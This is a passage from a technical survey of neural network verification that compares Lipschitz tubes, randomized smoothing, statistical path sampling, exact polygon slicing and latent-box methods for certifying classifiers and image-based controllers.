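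Underestimating L is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate makes the claimed tube too wide. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, warn that existing programs often compute norms by power iteration, which doesn't guarantee soundness. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. The matrix stretches no vector by more than its norm, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Tobler and colleagues also show that attackers can exploit errors in earlier certification programs, and they wrote a formally verified replacement. A crude but safe alternative is to take the absolute values of the matrix entries, multiply the largest row sum by the largest column sum, and take the square root of the product,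 which is never below the spectral norm.

Another option is to train networks whose Lipschitz constant is small by design. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys ten years of such work. These networks give a safe radius around each input without a separate verifier run. This could suit the detector, but a generator has to turn small latent changes into visible ones, which limits how small its constant can be.

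Even a good tube around a path covers very little of the latent space. For a path of length 8 in a 32-dimensional latent space, a Gaussian latent vector has a probability below 10⁻⁶⁶ of landing in a tube of radius 0.025 around the path.

Randomized smoothing gives wider tubes but changes the classifier. It replaces the classifier's answer with a majority vote over many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise added. If at least a fraction p of noisy copies get the same answer, the vote can't change within a radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) applies this to a generator's latent vectors and reports a radius of about 0.126 for σ = 0.05, which corresponds to p = 0.994.

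That radius applies to a single point. To surround a path with a tube of radius 0.1, an analyst could place such points about 0.15 apart. A path of length 8 would need 53 points, all with the same answer. The guarantee would hold only with high probability and would cover only the majority vote, so the original classifier might still fail inside the tube.

### Filling the space with tubes

Covering a region with parallel tubes is impractical in high dimensions. A cylinder of radius 1 in 32 dimensions has a 31-dimensional ball as its cross-section, and the cross-section of a tube of radius 0.1 has only 0.1³¹ times the volume. Covering the cylinder therefore takes at least 10³¹ tubes, and more because round cross-sections have to overlap to leave no gaps. At one tube per second, 10³¹ tubes would take about 3 × 10²³ years. With tubes of radius 0.025, the lower bound rises to about 5 × 10⁴⁹ tubes.

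The same calculation gives a minimum of 10 tubes in two dimensions, 100 in three and 10,000 in five. Covering a region with tubes is therefore realistic for a generator with two or three latent variables, but not for the face generators described earlier.

### Treating the paths as a sample

Instead of covering a region, an analyst can choose paths at random and draw a statistical conclusion about all paths of the same kind. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of n independent values between 0 and 1. It bounds the probability that this average differs from the population mean by t or more:

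probability ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

With 100 random pairs of images, setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = 0.136. The average attribute consistency over 100 paths therefore estimates the population average only to within about 0.14 at 95% confidence, even if the analyst knows every path's consistency exactly. ApproxLine's mean width of 0.002 per path adds almost nothing to this uncertainty. Reducing the statistical error to ±0.001 would require 1.8 million paths.

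If the goal is to learn about the population, computation is therefore better used on more paths than on tighter bounds for each. With 10,000 paths and bounds 0.02 wide on each, the final interval is about 0.05 wide, compared with 0.27 for 100 paths and bounds 0.002 wide.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same ±0.14 if an analyst tests only one random point on each of the 100 paths. Each point scores 1 if the property holds there and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected score is the average consistency. Knowing each path's exact consistency helps when the values vary little between paths. If they have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the usual normal approximation gives ±0.01 for 100 paths, against ±0.04 for 100 single points. However, this approximation can fail if rare paths have very low consistency and the sample includes none of them.

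Path analysis has a clearer advantage when the question is how many paths satisfy the property at every point, because testing single points can't support a claim about whole paths. If the analyst proves the property on all of 100 random paths, then with 95% confidence it holds everywhere on at least 97% of the paths in the population. To claim at least 99% with the same confidence, the analyst needs 299 random paths without a failure.

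These calculations require independent paths. Fifteen photographs form 105 pairs, but each photograph appears in 14 of them, so an unusual one affects all 14 results. The pairs must also be sampled from the population the question is about. If both photographs in each pair show the same celebrity and have matching labels, the results support conclusions about such pairs, not about arbitrary faces.

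### Guarantees for every threshold at once

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, use a more flexible form of statistical inference. They sample single inputs and measure the classifier's confidence on each one and how far it can move before its class changes. They want to support claims of the form "inputs with confidence of at least κ can move by at least ρ", and to choose κ and ρ after seeing the sample.

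If each input is a point with these two numbers as its coordinates, the counterexamples to such a claim fill a quadrant. A sample is an ε-net if it has at least one point in every quadrant whose probability is ε or more. So if the sample is an ε-net and contains no counterexamples to the claim, the probability of a counterexample is below ε.

The number of samples needed to get an ε-net depends on ε, the allowed chance of error and the simple shape of the quadrants, but not on the number of pixels or the size of the network. For a 1% chance of error, Blohm and colleagues used 31,635 samples with ε = 0.0025 and 989,534 samples with ε = 0.0001. The first setting limits counterexamples to 5% of confident inputs, and the second limits them to 1%.

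In 211 of 230 trials on 40 image classifiers, results on separate test images agreed with the guarantees. Some of the 19 violations may come from the sampling, since Blohm and colleagues added noise to existing images instead of collecting new ones. Their theorem for this situation replaces the bound ε/p by

(ε + Λ)/(p − Λ),

where p is the minimum share of inputs with the required confidence and Λ measures how much the sampled distribution differs from the real one. With ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.01, the bound is 1% if the distributions are identical. A difference of only Λ = 0.001 raises it to 12%.

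The same reasoning would work for paths, because it needs only independent draws and two numbers for each, which could be the detector's score at the start of the path and the lowest score along it. At 30 seconds per path, 31,635 paths would take 11 days on one graphics card. A claim fixed in advance takes much less computing time to test. If none of 1,840 random paths violates it, we can say with 99% confidence that fewer than 0.25% of all paths do.

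*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reduces the average computation per sample. Its method draws inputs from a generator, runs a computationally intensive estimate of local risk on only some of them, and fits a linear model to predict the risk of the others from their margins under random disturbances. The result is unreliable if the linear model's predictions are.

### From lines to polygons

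Raising the dimension of the input set from one to two allows two changes at once, such as turning a head while adding a mustache. The inputs are then the points e + αu + βv, where u and v are the directions of the two changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur extended their exact method to such slices in SyReNN. It stores each polygon as a list of corners in counterclockwise order, together with the neuron values at each corner, and works as follows:

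1. At an affine layer, apply the map to the values at every corner.
2. At a ReLU layer, look for a neuron that is positive at one corner of a polygon and negative at another.
3. Find the two points on the polygon's edges where this neuron is zero, using the same division as on a line, and cut the polygon between them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no neuron changes sign inside any polygon, then apply the ReLU.

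For example, take a triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), at which a neuron has the values −1, 1 and 3, respectively. The neuron is zero at (2, 0) on the bottom edge and at (0, 1) on the left edge. The line between these points separates a small triangle, where the neuron is off, from a four-sided polygon, where it is on. Exact shares of a slice are calculated from areas instead of the lengths used on a path. The small triangle has an area of 1 and the whole triangle an area of 8, so the neuron is off on exactly one eighth of the slice.

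Sotoudeh and Thakur tested SyReNN on eight slices of an aircraft network, varying the position of the other plane and fixing the heading and speeds. Each slice split into 30,769 to 38,965 polygons, which took 10.2 to 13.0 seconds on 16 processor cores. They compared this with DeepPoly, a convex verifier, after dividing each slice into a grid of boxes:

| Method | Time per slice | Result |
|---|---|---|
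| SyReNN | 10.2 to 13.0 seconds | Exact decision boundaries |
| DeepPoly, 625 boxes | 8.2 to 9.8 seconds | Most of the interesting region undecided |
| DeepPoly, 3,025 boxes | 39.0 to 46.7 seconds | A mediocre approximation |
| DeepPoly, 10,000 boxes | 127.5 to 152.5 seconds | Usable but still imprecise |

They also used the polygons to repair the network. For a suitable architecture, correcting the output at every polygon corner corrects it on the whole slice. They used this method to remove the pockets of strong turns described earlier and, in separate repairs, to correct the advice behind the aircraft and make the advisories symmetrical.

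Image networks are much harder to analyze in two dimensions. If breakpoints are about equally dense in both directions, the number of polygons grows roughly with the square of the number of pieces on a line. The smallest CIFAR10 classifier discussed earlier had about 2,600 pieces per line, which suggests almost 7 million polygons. Storing 60,000 neuron values for one corner of each polygon would take about 1.6 terabytes. As on a line, processing the region in parts would lower only the peak memory.

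Sotoudeh and Thakur also experimented with higher dimensions but found the overhead of tracking the geometry too high. In two dimensions, the order of a polygon's corners determines its edges. In three or more, a program also has to store relationships such as which corners form each face and which faces meet at each edge, and they knew of no equally compact way to do this. Their algorithm can take exponential time even in two dimensions, although this didn't happen in their tests. For the entire input space, the #P-hardness result of Stargalla and colleagues applies even to networks with one hidden layer.

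### Whole boxes of latent vectors

A two-dimensional slice still has zero volume in a latent space with more than two dimensions. Covering a region with nonzero volume requires letting every latent variable vary, which usually means giving up exactness. Covering such a region is easiest when the generator has very few inputs.

In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) trained a generator whose two inputs are a vehicle's distance from a lane marker and its angle to the marker. The generator draws a black-and-white road image of 16 by 16 pixels, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. They divided the range of distances and angles into a grid of 20 by 20 cells. For each cell, they used dReal, a solver that can handle smooth activation functions, to check whether the estimate is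 within 0.25 meters of the true distance.

In 208 hours, the solver proved the property on 218 cells (55%), found counterexamples in 56 (14%) and left 126 (32%) undecided. The 55% is a guaranteed lower bound on the share of the region where the property holds. The counterexamples don't give a useful upper bound, because a cell with one bad point may satisfy the property almost everywhere else. Each counterexample is easy to understand because it is a specific distance and angle.

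Serrano and colleagues then added a latent variable for breaks in the lane marker. The solver verified 89 of 242 cells (37%), found counterexamples in 88 and left 65 undecided. They also changed the distance network, loosened the tolerance to 0.5 meters and examined a much smaller range of distances, so the lower success rate isn't simply the effect of the third dimension. They kept the number of cells low by dividing the new variable into only two parts. Twenty parts in each of three dimensions would have given 8,000 cells.

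Hanspal and Alessio Lomuscio compared sets of different dimensions in the framework described earlier, which bypasses the generator. They tested a "segment" between two encodings, an "axis" along which one latent variable changes, and a "region" in which all latent variables can change by up to ε. On CelebA faces, the verifier proved 88% to 99% of the segment queries, averaging 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per successful proof. Along axes trained to represent a specific change, many inputs were provably safe for almost the entire range. For regions in 32 dimensions, the largest ε at which the verifier proved anything was 0.01, and it succeeded on fewer than 10% of the queries.

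These results also suggest that the segments discussed earlier were true lines rather than whole boxes. Such boxes would normally be much wider than 0.02 in most directions, and the verifier could hardly have proved nearly all of them while failing on most of the tiny regions.

A region with ε = 0.01 is small even though it has volume in all 32 dimensions. A Gaussian latent vector falls in it with probability below 10⁻⁶⁶, as with the tube above.

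Without the shortcut, Hanspal's verifier did much worse even on segments. When it analyzed a large decoder as well as the smaller face classifier, it proved none of 100 segment queries, found counterexamples for 42 and timed out on the other 58. But the shortcut makes counterexamples less reliable. Only 34% of the CelebA counterexamples were still misclassified after the decoder turned them into images, although a short local search from each one then found a valid counterexample.

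### Newer work on latent boxes

Most later work on latent boxes keeps the number of inputs small. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) joins a generator to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. It checks how well the generator covers real images by finding the closest image the generator can produce to each training image. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) uses a generator with five inputs (a distance and four latent variables), followed by a controller that estimates the distance from the image.

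Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe benchmarks based on both kinds of generator. The taxiway benchmark has two inputs for the aircraft's state and two latent variables, each between −0.8 and 0.8. The vehicle-distance benchmark described earlier has five inputs, and its networks have 500,000 to 68 million parameters. So verifiers can now handle large generators if the input sets are small and low-dimensional.

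*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* presents SEVIN, which encloses the encodings for each control action in a convex polytope. SEVIN uses eight latent dimensions and driving images of 80 by 64 pixels, and it can enlarge each polytope slightly in every direction. On unaltered images, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved all five properties for both steering networks, in 0.4 to 0.8 seconds each. Serrano's solver took about half an hour per cell on much smaller networks, so the solver, rather than the use of boxes, accounted for much of that time.

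SEVIN's regions may be smaller than they appear. The encodings must lie within two standard deviations of their mean, measured as Euclidean distance across all eight dimensions. If the encodings follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction, only about 14% of them are that close. One formula also selects the images for each action by the controller's output rather than the correct action. Taken literally, this excludes the images that the controller gets wrong. Elsewhere the paper uses the recorded actions as labels, which would avoid the problem.

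The irrelevant background variation discussed earlier is also a problem for latent boxes. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, the generator with free latent variables produced sets of reachable vehicle states 2.0 to 637 times as large as those from the model without them. Removing the variables makes the proofs tighter, but the proofs then no longer cover changes in the background.

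### Choosing a set for the question

| Approach | What it establishes | Tightness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube around a path | Property holds within m/L of the path | Often very loose, because L is an overestimate | One path analysis and a bound on L |
| Many parallel tubes | Property holds in a whole volume | As loose as each tube | At least 10³¹ tubes in the 32-dimensional example |
| Random sample of paths | Average or share for a population, with a stated confidence | ±0.14 for an average over 100 paths | Four times as many paths to halve the error |
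| Polygons in a slice | Property holds at every point of two combined changes | Exact, apart from rounding | About 10 seconds for a small aircraft network, possibly terabytes for image networks |
| Latent boxes | Property holds in a region where all latent variables vary | Some cells remain undecided | Under a second to many days, rising steeply with dimension |

A proof on a line covers the whole requirement when the requirement has only one parameter and everything else stays fixed. In the head-on aircraft encounter, only the distance varied, so the line contains every case the proof needs to cover. The same is true of a fixed photograph that gradually darkens, or of an applicant whose income rises along a given schedule. In a latent space, the proof has this coverage only if the chosen direction corresponds to the parameter.

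If two parameters can vary independently, the right set to analyze is a polygon, because lines along each axis miss combinations of the two. Answering a question about typical users requires a random sample. If an attacker can choose any small change, the analyst needs to analyze a tube or a box.

Many practical questions have one important parameter and a few minor ones. For a generator that draws a vehicle at a given distance, the distance matters most, and four latent variables describe the surroundings. A line with the surroundings fixed covers one scene at every distance. To also cover slightly different scenes, the analyst can divide the distance into many short intervals and give each latent variable a small range, so that each interval and the latent ranges form a box. A thousand intervals require a thousand boxes, whereas dividing all five inputs that finely would require 10¹⁵.
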